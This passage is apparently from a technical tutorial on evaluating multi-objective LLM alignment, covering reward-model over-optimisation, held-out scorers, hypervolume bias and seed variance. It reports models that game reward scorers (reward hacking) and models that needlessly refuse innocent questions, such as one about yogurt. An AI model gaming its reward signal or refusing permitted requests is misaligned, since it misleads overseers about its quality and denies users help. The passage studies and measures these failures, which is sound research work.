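How much harm to accept for a given gain in helpfulness is a value judgement that rescaling can't settle. Min-max scaling treats the full ranges of the two scores as equally important, and standardising treats one standard deviation of each as equally important. Even with perfect calibration, someone still has to decide whether gaining one rating point for helpfulness makes up for losing one for harmlessness. A company that builds a writing assistant and one that runs a crisis line could reasonably decide differently using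 the same scores.

Researchers can make this judgement easier by reporting the exchange rate at which the result changes. For the models at (2, 5) and (3, 3), a user with equal weights prefers the first if a point of helpfulness is worth less than two points of harmlessness, and the second if it is worth more. The people responsible for the decision can then look at pairs of responses where one is about one point more helpful and the other about two points more harmless, and say which they prefer.

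## Testing the result with scorers not used in training

Rescaling changes how much each point counts, but not which responses earn points. If a reward model gives high scores to some bad responses, training on its scores makes those responses more common, and any measure based on those scores shows an improvement. Researchers can check for this problem by scoring the same responses with a held-out scorer, meaning a reward model, judge or classifier that played no part in training the models being compared.

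### How a score can rise while quality falls

A reward model learns from a limited number of judgements, so it overrates some responses and underrates others. Training a language model against it favours high-scoring responses, including those that score highly only by mistake. Over-optimisation is training past the point where quality stops improving but the score still rises.

Measuring this with human judges would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label the better response in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of these labels. When they optimised language models against the proxies, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

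Their formulas use the KL divergence, which measures how much the optimised model's response probabilities differ from those of the initial model. Write $d$ for its square root. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score is approximately

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

and for reinforcement learning it is approximately $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=0.25$, for example, the first formula gives a peak of 4 at $d=4$, and the whole gain is gone at $d=8$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

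Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) analyses mathematically how far developers should optimise given the number of comparisons they have.

Part of the gap between score and quality is simple statistics. Suppose a proxy's score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. When one selects responses for a high score, the expected share of the gain that is real is

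$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality}+\text{variance of error}}.$$

If the variances are equal, half the gain is real. Quality would still rise with the score, but more slowly. Since the gold score fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors do not fit these assumptions or that something else is also going wrong.

### Why the ends of a front are most exposed

A model trained with all the weight on helpfulness is under the most pressure to exploit the helpfulness scorer's mistakes. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the initial model. Lee and colleagues give the ideal result of such training, in which the probability of each response is its initial probability multiplied by a factor proportional to

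$$\exp\left(\frac{w\,h+(1-w)\,s}{\lambda}\right).$$

Here $h$ and $s$ are the response's helpfulness and harmlessness scores, $w$ is the weight on helpfulness, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. At the strength of 0.2 that Lee and colleagues list, overrating a response's helpfulness by one point makes it 148 times as likely, relative to other responses, when $w=1$, but only 12 times as likely when $w=0.5$. Real training does not reach this ideal, but it still favors overrated responses more strongly in the specialist than in the balanced model. The balanced model's responses also have to score well on harmlessness, which rules out some of the scoring mistakes that a specialist can exploit.

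A front can therefore extend further at its ends without the models there being any better. Suppose that held-out scorers, using the same scales as the original ones, give B's models the same scores as before but lower the best score of each specialist in A from 5 to 3.5. A is now {(1, 3.5), (3.5, 1)}, so B dominates it. A's expected utility for evenly spread user weights falls from 4 to 2.875, below B's 3.375. Hypervolume from a distant reference point, which was higher for A because of its extremes, is now higher for B too.

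The image-generation experiments by Ba and colleagues include an extreme case, a model trained on a single reward called CLIP. CLIP and ICT measure how well an image matches its text, while HPS and HP predict human preference. The table shows the percentage change from the original model:

| Training steps | CLIP | ICT | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +3.40 | +0.26 | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| 300 | +6.56 | +4.45 | −2.58 | −1.00 |
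| 400 | +7.27 | +6.16 | −2.78 | −4.38 |

In the last 100 steps, the CLIP score rose by only 0.7 percentage points, while HP fell by 3.4. This looks like over-optimisation, but it could also be an ordinary trade-off, as Ba and colleagues describe it. HPS and HP measure a different goal from CLIP, and the other score for text matching, ICT, rose throughout. Researchers need a second scorer for the same goal to tell the two explanations apart.

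### What a second reward model can miss

In 2023, two teams tried to reduce over-optimisation with ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They scored each response by the lowest of the five scores, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-$n$ sampling, neither method led to over-optimisation, even when the team reversed 25% of the training labels. With reinforcement learning, both methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the initial model to prevent it.

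Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles helped but did not solve the problem. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. For helpfulness, the smallest models averaged 66.7% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

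The differences appeared when the team used one reward model to pick the best of several responses. Reward models from other pretraining runs scored the chosen responses much lower than reward models from the same run did. When choosing from 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best one more than half the time. Accuracy on ordinary pairs is therefore weak evidence that a scorer will work on optimised models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also says that a reward model needs to be reliable on the kinds of responses that optimisation favours.

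These results also suggest that a held-out scorer built on the same base model as the training scorer is a weak check. Ensembles that save compute by sharing most of one network have a similar weakness. According to the review in *UMM-RM* (2025), ensembles whose members each add their own small set of parameters resist reward hacking better than ensembles whose members differ only in a final linear layer.

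Even in the more varied ensembles, the reward models shared some errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, and that summaries became too long when trained for quality and too short when trained for factual accuracy. In one example, every reward model gave a good score to a long reply that did not answer the question.

An error shared by the training and held-out scorers can make a held-out result look better than it is. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality, with variance 1, an error common to both scorers, with variance 0.5, and the scorer's own error, also with variance 0.5. If all these are independent and normally distributed, selecting responses that score 4 points above average on the training scorer raises true quality by 2 points on average, the shared error by 1 and the training scorer's own error by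 1. The held-out scorer then shows an average gain of 3 points, which overstates the gain in true quality by 1 point.

Methods without a reward model, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), can over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula above also fits these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. Correcting for length did not remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds the same pattern across reinforcement learning, DPO and best-of-$n$ selection, sometimes before the first pass through the training data is complete. Retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less.

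Scorers can also be unreliable on unfamiliar prompts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tested several remedies on prompts from a different source than the reward models' training data. GRM, which also trains the reward model to generate text, improved the gold score under reinforcement learning but not under best-of-$n$ sampling. ODIN, which separates quality from length, improved it only under best-of-$n$ sampling. The team's own method, which also trains the reward model on ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity, did better in both settings. These results are a reason to check a scorer on the prompts and training methods being compared. MAESTRO's main reward models, for example, were trained on HH-RLHF, but Lee and colleagues also use them on BeaverTails prompts.

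### MAESTRO under new reward models

After training and testing their models, Lee and colleagues scored every method's existing responses with two new reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, that none of the methods had used in training. Because the responses were the same, any change in the fronts must come from the scorers.

MAESTRO still had the outermost front on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, but the front of Rewards-in-Context fell well inside those of the methods trained with reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues attribute this to training Rewards-in-Context on prompts that contain the reward models' scores, which may teach it to write what those models score highly rather than to meet the goals themselves.

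This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it directly. The reinforcement-learning methods also trained on the original reward models' scores, so they could have exploited the same errors. Training Rewards-in-Context on labels from the new scorers and testing it with the old ones would be more informative. If it then did well on the new scorers and badly on the old, the explanation would be much stronger. Rewards-in-Context already had the smallest hypervolume on BeaverTails under the original scorers, so the new scorers mainly worsened a result that was already weak.

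The check makes it less likely that MAESTRO's lead comes from errors specific to the original reward models. However, it uses only one new scorer per goal and does not cover humour or summarisation.

### The refusals on HH-RLHF

Every method refused some innocent questions on HH-RLHF, such as the one about yogurt. The training scorer gave these refusals positive scores, but the new scorer gave them negative scores. Performance on both goals got worse in the half of each front where harmlessness had more weight.

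The change of sign alone is weak evidence, because pairwise training does not fix a reward model's zero. The shape of the fronts is better evidence, because prompt offsets do not affect it. If putting more weight on harmlessness lowers both new scores, a user who wants more harmlessness gets less of it, at least according to the new scorer. In the running example, a new score of (1, 0) for A's safe specialist would mean that A's helpful specialist, at (5, 1), dominates it, leaving A with only one useful model.

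The new scorer's rating of the refusals as harmful is less clearly correct. Declining to discuss yogurt is unhelpful but harmless. A scorer that measured only harmlessness would probably give the refusal and a good answer about the same score, and the helpfulness scorer would penalise the refusal. The new harmlessness scorer may therefore partly measure general quality. The training scorer's fault is more serious, because it rewards models for refusing when a harmless answer is available.

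BeaverTails did not show the problem because its prompts are mostly harmful, so refusals should score well with both harmlessness scorers. That makes it a sensible test of which method handles harmful requests best. But the models trained on BeaverTails used the same harmlessness reward model, so they may have learned the same behavior without the test showing it. MAESTRO's refusal to say which animals one can hunt for fun suggests that they did.

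### Testing for needless refusal

Testing for needless refusal requires harmless prompts, preferably ones that sound dangerous. For example, "How do I kill a process on my computer?" is a harmless counterpart to a question about killing a person. Researchers can count refusals of both harmless and harmful prompts at every setting, without using a reward model's scores.

Suppose A's safe specialist refuses 98% of harmful requests and 85% of harmless ones, while B's safer model refuses 90% and 10%. On a test with only harmful requests, the specialist looks slightly better. If refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones count as correct, the specialist is right 56.5% of the time on an equal mix and B's model is right 90% of the time. A model that refused everything would be right 50% of the time.

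Someone needs to read a sample of the answers, because refusal rates don't measure their quality. A model can avoid an explicit refusal by giving vague advice, or appear to comply with a harmful request but give useless instructions.

### Re-scoring a whole comparison

A held-out scorer should differ from the training scorer in both its data and its base model. For models trained with HH-RLHF reward models, a scorer built on another base model and trained on BeaverTails judgements would meet both conditions. A larger reward model trained on the same judgements as the training scorer would be less independent. When Eisenstein and colleagues used such a model as an evaluator, they added an unrelated language model as a judge because the reward models' errors might be correlated.

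Methods that never train against a reward model can still lack an independent test. In *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models with DPO on HH-RLHF data and plotted fronts with the two GPT-2 reward models that Lee and colleagues use to train MAESTRO. The DPO training did not use these scorers, but they learned from the same dataset, so a bias in its labels could affect both the aligned models and their evaluation.

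Researchers also need to check that the two scorers agree before optimisation begins. They can use both to score pairs of responses from the initial model, then compare the results with human choices. If the scorers agree on these pairs but disagree on the trained models' responses, over-optimisation is a likely cause. If they disagree from the start, one may be less accurate, or the people who labelled their data may have understood "harmless" differently. Having the scorers compare refusals with good answers to innocent questions could have exposed the yogurt problem before training.

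The new scores have their own units and zero, so hypervolumes under the old and new scorers can't be meaningfully compared. Researchers can instead compare methods under each pair of scorers, using a reference point chosen for that pair. For each method, they can also count how many settings remain undominated and check whether putting more weight on a goal still raises the score for that goal.

To see where over-optimisation begins, they can plot the gains on the training and held-out scorers against the user's weight. Gao and colleagues make scores easier to compare by shifting each reward model's scores so that the initial model averages zero. If each scorer's scores are also divided by their spread on the initial model's responses, a gap that grows towards the ends of a front would fit the explanation above. A constant gap might only mean that one scorer's scores rise less for the same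 improvement.

Reporting several held-out scorers separately is better than combining them. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that taking the lowest or median score is meaningless if each reward model adds its own offset to the scores for each prompt. In their ensembles, they keep these offsets close to zero by adding a small penalty on the sum of the two scores in each training pair. Researchers using existing reward models usually cannot add this penalty, but they can still report whether each model ranks the sets in the same order.

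### Using LLM judges

A language model used as a judge can have different training data from the reward models and can follow written instructions about each goal. Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2, which had not been trained on their reward models' data. Because judges can favour a response for its position, they presented each pair in both orders, collected eight verdicts per order and took a majority vote. They cite earlier evidence that this kind of evaluation correlates well with human judgement.

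Human annotators often disagree with each other, which limits how closely a judge can match them. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between annotators at 60–75%, so a judge that agrees with an individual person 70% of the time may be about as good as another person. Consistent bias matters more than random disagreement, because random errors largely cancel over many prompts, while a judge that always prefers longer answers will keep favouring a method that produces them.

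One can check for a shared bias toward longer answers by repeating the comparison on pairs of responses of similar length. If a method's lead disappears, length probably explains much of it, though longer answers can also be more useful. If the lead remains, another bias the scorers share could still be responsible, such as one toward lists or a confident tone.

The choice of which models to judge also matters. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the best-performing model from each method and found that their method won on most of the goals. This is evidence that their best model is good, but it provides little evidence about the rest of the front. A method could win this comparison with one model that balances the goals well, even if the models at the ends of its front exploit the reward models.

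### What people should compare

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluating the final system with new human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests as well as the reward score. People do not have to judge every model in the two methods' sets. They can compare the most helpful model from each set, the most harmless and one from the middle, without knowing which method produced which response. The prompts need to include harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them.

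It also helps to compare each end of a front with a more moderate model from the same method. Suppose a steerable model's training score for helpfulness rises by a point when a user raises the helpfulness weight from 0.8 to 1. People can read responses to the same prompts at both weights and say which are more helpful. If they see no improvement, or prefer the responses at 0.8, the gain along the last part of the front is only in the training score.

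With 100 prompts and two methods, the three comparisons between methods and the four within them require 700 pairs of responses. Judging each pair separately on helpfulness and harmlessness takes 1,400 judgements. This is far fewer than comparing all settings would require, and the judgements focus on the models whose reward scores are least trustworthy.

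## How certain the ranking is

If researchers retrained the models from two methods and tested them on new prompts, the scores would change and the methods' ranking might reverse. A ranking is convincing only if the lead is large compared with these changes. Random errors in the scores also tend to inflate hypervolume, more for some sets than for others.

### Where the variation comes from

| Source | What varies | How to measure it |
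|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Random choices during training, such as the order of the data, and therefore the models | Train each method several times |
| Prompts | Which requests happen to be in the test | Resample the prompts |
| Sampled responses | The random choice of tokens | Generate several responses to each prompt |
| Scorer | Which responses earn points | Score the same responses with a held-out scorer |

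A larger test reduces the variation from prompts and sampled responses, but not the variation from training or the scorer. Even with 100,000 prompts, a precisely measured difference between two models could be due to luck in their training runs.

Suppose researchers use $n$ prompts and generate $k$ responses to each. The variance of the average difference between two models is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_p^2+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{k}\right),$$

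where $\sigma_p^2$ is how much the true difference varies between prompts, and $\sigma_r^2$ is how much the measured difference varies when both models answer the same prompt again. If both equal 1, one response to each of 3,000 prompts gives a variance of 0.00067, while four responses to each of 750 prompts give 0.00167. For a fixed number of responses, new prompts are more useful than repeated answers.

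### An interval for the difference

Researchers can estimate the uncertainty from prompts without generating anything new, by a method that statisticians call the bootstrap:

1. Take the scores of the individual responses, and fix the reference point and any rescaling.
2. Draw as many prompts as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
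3. Recompute every model's average on both goals, using the same draw of prompts for all of them.
4. Remove the dominated models from each set and compute the indicator.
5. Record one method's value minus the other's.
6. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Using the same draw of prompts matters because some prompts produce high or low scores for every model. Suppose each model's scores on 3,000 prompts have a standard deviation of 2, and two models' scores on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the difference between their averages is 0.023 with a shared draw and 0.052 with separate draws. For the same reason, two methods' separate intervals can overlap even though one method is ahead in nearly every resample.

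The reference point needs to stay the same in every resample, because otherwise one poor model could change every method's hypervolume.

If each prompt has one response, the interval already includes the variation from sampling responses, because each prompt is resampled together with its response. If prompts have several responses, researchers can also resample the responses within each prompt.

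In the running example, B leads A by 3 when the reference point is (0, 0). If every score has an independent standard error of 0.1, the interval for this lead is roughly 1.6 to 4.4. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specialists' scores on the quality they are weaker at. For example, an error of 0.1 in the helpful specialist's harmlessness score changes A's hypervolume by 0.4, compared with 0.1 for the same error in its helpfulness score.

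### Why measured hypervolume runs high

Suppose two models both have true scores of (3, 3), and each measured score is independently 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low, with equal probability. The true hypervolume from (0, 0) is 9. The expected measured hypervolume of one model alone is also 9, the average of its four possible rectangle areas (12.25, 8.75, 8.75 and 6.25).

For two models, add the two rectangles and subtract their overlap. The overlap is as wide as the lower of the two helpfulness scores and as high as the lower of the two harmlessness scores. The lower of two scores is 3.5 a quarter of the time and 2.5 otherwise, so it averages 2.75. The expected hypervolume is therefore

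$$9+9-2.75^2=10.44.$$

Errors that raise a score add new area, while errors that lower one often remove area that the other model still covers. With $n$ such models, the expected value is $12.25-5/2^n-(3/4)^n$:

| Number of models, all truly at (3, 3) | Expected measured hypervolume |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 10.44 |
| 5 | 11.86 |
| 11 | 12.21 |

Eleven identical models thus appear to have a hypervolume 36% above the true one, which is another reason to compare sets of equal size.

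The bias is smaller when models are far apart. With the same errors, A's expected hypervolume equals its true value of 9, because neither specialist can make up for an error in the other. B's models are close together, and its expected hypervolume is 12.73 instead of 12. From a reference point of (−1, −1), both sets have a true hypervolume of 20, but random errors alone would put B ahead on average, at 20.98 to A's 20.

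The bootstrap gives a rough estimate of this bias. Each resample adds new random errors to scores that already contain some, so the average hypervolume over the resamples tends to be higher than the measured one. If the average is 0.4 higher, the measured value is probably about 0.4 too high.

*Pessimistic Off-Policy Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) proves that if all scores lie between 0 and 1, hypervolume is wrong by at most the sum of the errors in all the scores. For eleven models and two goals, with every score accurate to within 0.01, that limit is 0.22. The true limit in this case is only about 0.02, because raising every score by 0.01 adds just two strips to the area, each 0.01 wide and no longer than 1.

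Other measures have the same problem if they use the best of several noisy scores. Branke (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise*, added random errors of increasing size to a fixed set of solutions. As the largest possible error grew from 0.01 to 0.2, the R2 indicator with linear utilities improved from 12.75 to 7.06 (lower is better), even though the solutions hadn't changed. Branke proposes a version in which each simulated user picks a solution by its measured scores, but the indicator is calculated from that solution's true scores. Its value worsened from 12.96 to 13.41 as the errors grew, because users made worse choices.

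A user who cares only about helpfulness and is choosing between the two models at (3, 3) picks the one with the higher measured score. That score averages 3.25, but the model's true helpfulness is still 3. The inner product avoids this bias because it uses the model returned for each request and doesn't select a model by its measured score. The minimum return tends to be too low because it is the lowest of several noisy scores. The preference gap tends to be too wide.

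Branke leaves a corrected hypervolume to future work. For artificial test problems, researchers can avoid the bias by using the error-free scores, as *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2021) does. Nobody has error-free scores for language models, but researchers can get closer to them by using more prompts.

### Choosing the front on one set of prompts and measuring it on another

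Testing on a second set of prompts can reveal much of the bias. Suppose researchers test the eleven identical models and keep one that no other model beats on either goal. There is a 96% chance that at least one model scores (3.5, 3.5), which gives a hypervolume of 12.25. On new prompts, the chosen model has an expected hypervolume of 9, so its apparent advantage disappears.

Some bias remains if several similar models stay on the front, because their errors on the new prompts can again add area. Researchers can remove this bias completely for expected utility by choosing the best model for each user weight on one half of the prompts, then averaging the chosen models' weighted scores on the other half.

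In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues studied how fronts change between datasets, using ordinary prediction models instead of language models. They tried random settings of a random forest and a linear classifier on credit data with 1,000 entries, aiming for both precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the model finds). They chose the undominated settings on a validation set of 200 entries, then measured them on a separate test set of the same size.

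Some of the chosen models dominated others on the test data, so it was no longer clear which ones should count. Removing the dominated ones would flatter the method, because a user who relied on the validation scores might have picked one of them. Feurer and colleagues therefore compute an optimistic hypervolume, from the chosen models that remain undominated, and a pessimistic one, from those that turn out worst. The test columns show the range between the two:

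| Settings tried | Forest, validation | Forest, test | Linear, validation | Linear, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.565–0.583 | 0.580 | 0.597–0.599 |
| 100 | 0.636 | 0.597–0.613 | 0.594 | 0.563–0.580 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.606–0.627 | 0.633 | 0.586–0.599 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.572–0.638 | 0.634 | 0.564–0.592 |

Hypervolume on the validation data can only rise as researchers try more settings, but on the test data it sometimes fell. Between 200 and 500 settings, the linear classifier's validation result rose slightly while both of its test measures fell.

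Feurer and colleagues call one method better only if its pessimistic value is above the other's optimistic value. By this rule, the linear classifier is better after 50 settings and the forest is better after 200, while the result after 500 is unclear. They also call the result after 100 unclear, but the forest is ahead in their own figures, at 0.597 against 0.580.

These ranges come from a single split of a small dataset and are not confidence intervals. Feurer and colleagues chose the dataset partly because its results vary a lot. A narrow range such as 0.597–0.599 means that the chosen models stayed on the front, but another split might still give a different value. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* recommends repeating the split and averaging the indicator. It also suggests finding the undominated models again on the test data, a step that Feurer and colleagues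 criticise as too generous.

Researchers can split the test prompts in half, find the undominated settings on one half, and count how many remain undominated on the other. If many drop out, the neighbouring settings are too similar to distinguish with the test prompts.

### Variation between training runs

Resampling prompts does not measure how much the results depend on luck in training. A steerable model's eleven settings all come from the same training run, so a lucky run can improve the whole front, and the eleven results are not independent evidence that the method is good. Researchers need to repeat the training, and the GPU time this takes depends heavily on the method. Based on the figures Lee and colleagues report, five runs of MAESTRO would take about 45 GPU hours, while doing all of MORLHF's runs five times would take about 510.

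If repeating every method is too expensive, researchers can retrain only the two leading ones. It is then fairer to compare them on the new runs alone, because luck in the original runs may have helped put them in the lead.

Researchers also have to decide how to combine the runs. Suppose one run of a method produces a single model at (5, 1), and another produces one at (1, 5). Each has a hypervolume of 5 measured from (0, 0), so the average is 5. Averaging the score vectors first gives (3, 3), with a hypervolume of 9, although neither run produced such a model. Charts of fronts averaged over seeds can likewise show scores that no run achieved.

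In *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation*, Tu, Kantas and colleagues (2024) recommend combining the uncertain outcomes first when only the total over many repetitions matters, and reducing each outcome to a single number first when every individual outcome has to be good. A company usually trains a model once and then releases it, so it makes more sense to compute the indicator for each run and then average the results.

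An average over runs still hides which trade-offs a method achieves reliably. An attainment function shows this by giving, for each point in score space, the probability that a training run produces at least one model that matches or exceeds the point on both goals:

$$\alpha(q)=P(\text{some model } p \text{ in the set has } p\ge q).$$

Researchers estimate it by the share of their runs that succeed. Suppose a method produces set B in three of five runs and set A in the other two:

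| Minimum scores (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Runs that meet them |
|---|---|
| (3.5, 1) | 100% |
| (3, 3) | 60% |
| (5, 1) | 40% |
| (4, 4) | 0% |

Researchers can draw the boundary of the region that at least half of the runs reach, which here is the staircase of B. They can also draw boundaries for the region that all runs reach, which has an area of 6, and the region that at least one run reaches, which has an area of 15. The gap between these areas means that the outcome of a single run is quite uncertain.

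Researchers can also calculate the average hypervolume from the attainment function by multiplying each part of the area by the share of runs that reach it and adding up the results. In this example the total is 10.8, the same as the average of three values of 12 and two of 9. To compare two methods, researchers can subtract one function from the other and colour the chart by the difference, which shows where each method is more reliable. But with only five runs, the estimated probabilities move in steps of 20 percentage points, so small differences mean little.

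### How secure published first places are

On Reddit summaries, MAESTRO's lead over Bone Soups in hypervolume is 0.008, much less than the variation between its own runs. If results from separate runs are roughly normally distributed, a 95% interval for this lead goes from about −0.13 to 0.14, and a new run of MAESTRO would beat a new run of Bone Soups about 53% of the time. Lee and colleagues say MAESTRO has the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of goals. This is true of the averages, but the evidence does not establish that MAESTRO ranks first on the Reddit summary pair.

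The results on BeaverTails, in the first two rows below, are much clearer. The table gives average hypervolumes over five seeds, plus or minus one standard deviation:

| Goals | MAESTRO | Bone Soups | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 10.590 ± 0.221 | 9.475 ± 0.107 | 0.84 to 1.39 |
| Humour and helpfulness | 8.867 ± 0.279 | 6.976 ± 0.373 | 1.40 to 2.38 |
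| Summary quality and faithfulness | 1.478 ± 0.111 | 1.470 ± 0.026 | −0.13 to 0.14 |

These intervals assume that each seed is a separate training run. If all runs answered the same prompts, the intervals leave out the variation between prompts. That variation would have to be very large to reverse the BeaverTails results.

On the summarisation task, each of the four measures has a different winner, but the same calculation shows that not all of these wins are secure. Panacea leads Bone Soups by 0.025 on the inner product, with an interval of about −0.005 to 0.055, so this lead is also uncertain. Bone Soups' win on minimum return and Rewards-in-Context's win on smallest gap are secure. The measures still disagree, but Bone Soups could plausibly be first on three of the four.

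The choice of which runs to report can matter as much as the number of runs. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly. Their method changes the weights on these goals or the size of the reward during training. With REINFORCE, one of three training algorithms they used, runs with identical settings improved at very different speeds, so they ran each method three times and reported the run that converged fastest.

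Lu and colleagues disclosed this rule and applied it to both their own method and the baselines, but it can still favour a method whose results vary more. The best of three normally distributed results is, on average, 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. For hypervolume on the summarisation task, reporting the best of three would raise MAESTRO's expected result by 0.094 and that of Bone Soups by 0.022, so MAESTRO's lead would grow from 0.008 to 0.080 without either method improving. Lu and colleagues selected for speed rather than final scores, so the effect on their results depends on how closely speed and final scores are related.

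With REINFORCE and weights that favour accuracy, the hypervolume-guided method averaged 80.5% accuracy across its front, against 78.9% for fixed weights. The paper gives no spread across the three runs, so readers cannot tell whether the 1.6-point difference is due to chance. Its fronts consist of undominated checkpoints saved during training. If the same problems were used to choose and score these checkpoints, the front would look better than it is. Reporting all three runs, with the checkpoints chosen on separate problems, would have answered both questions without further training.
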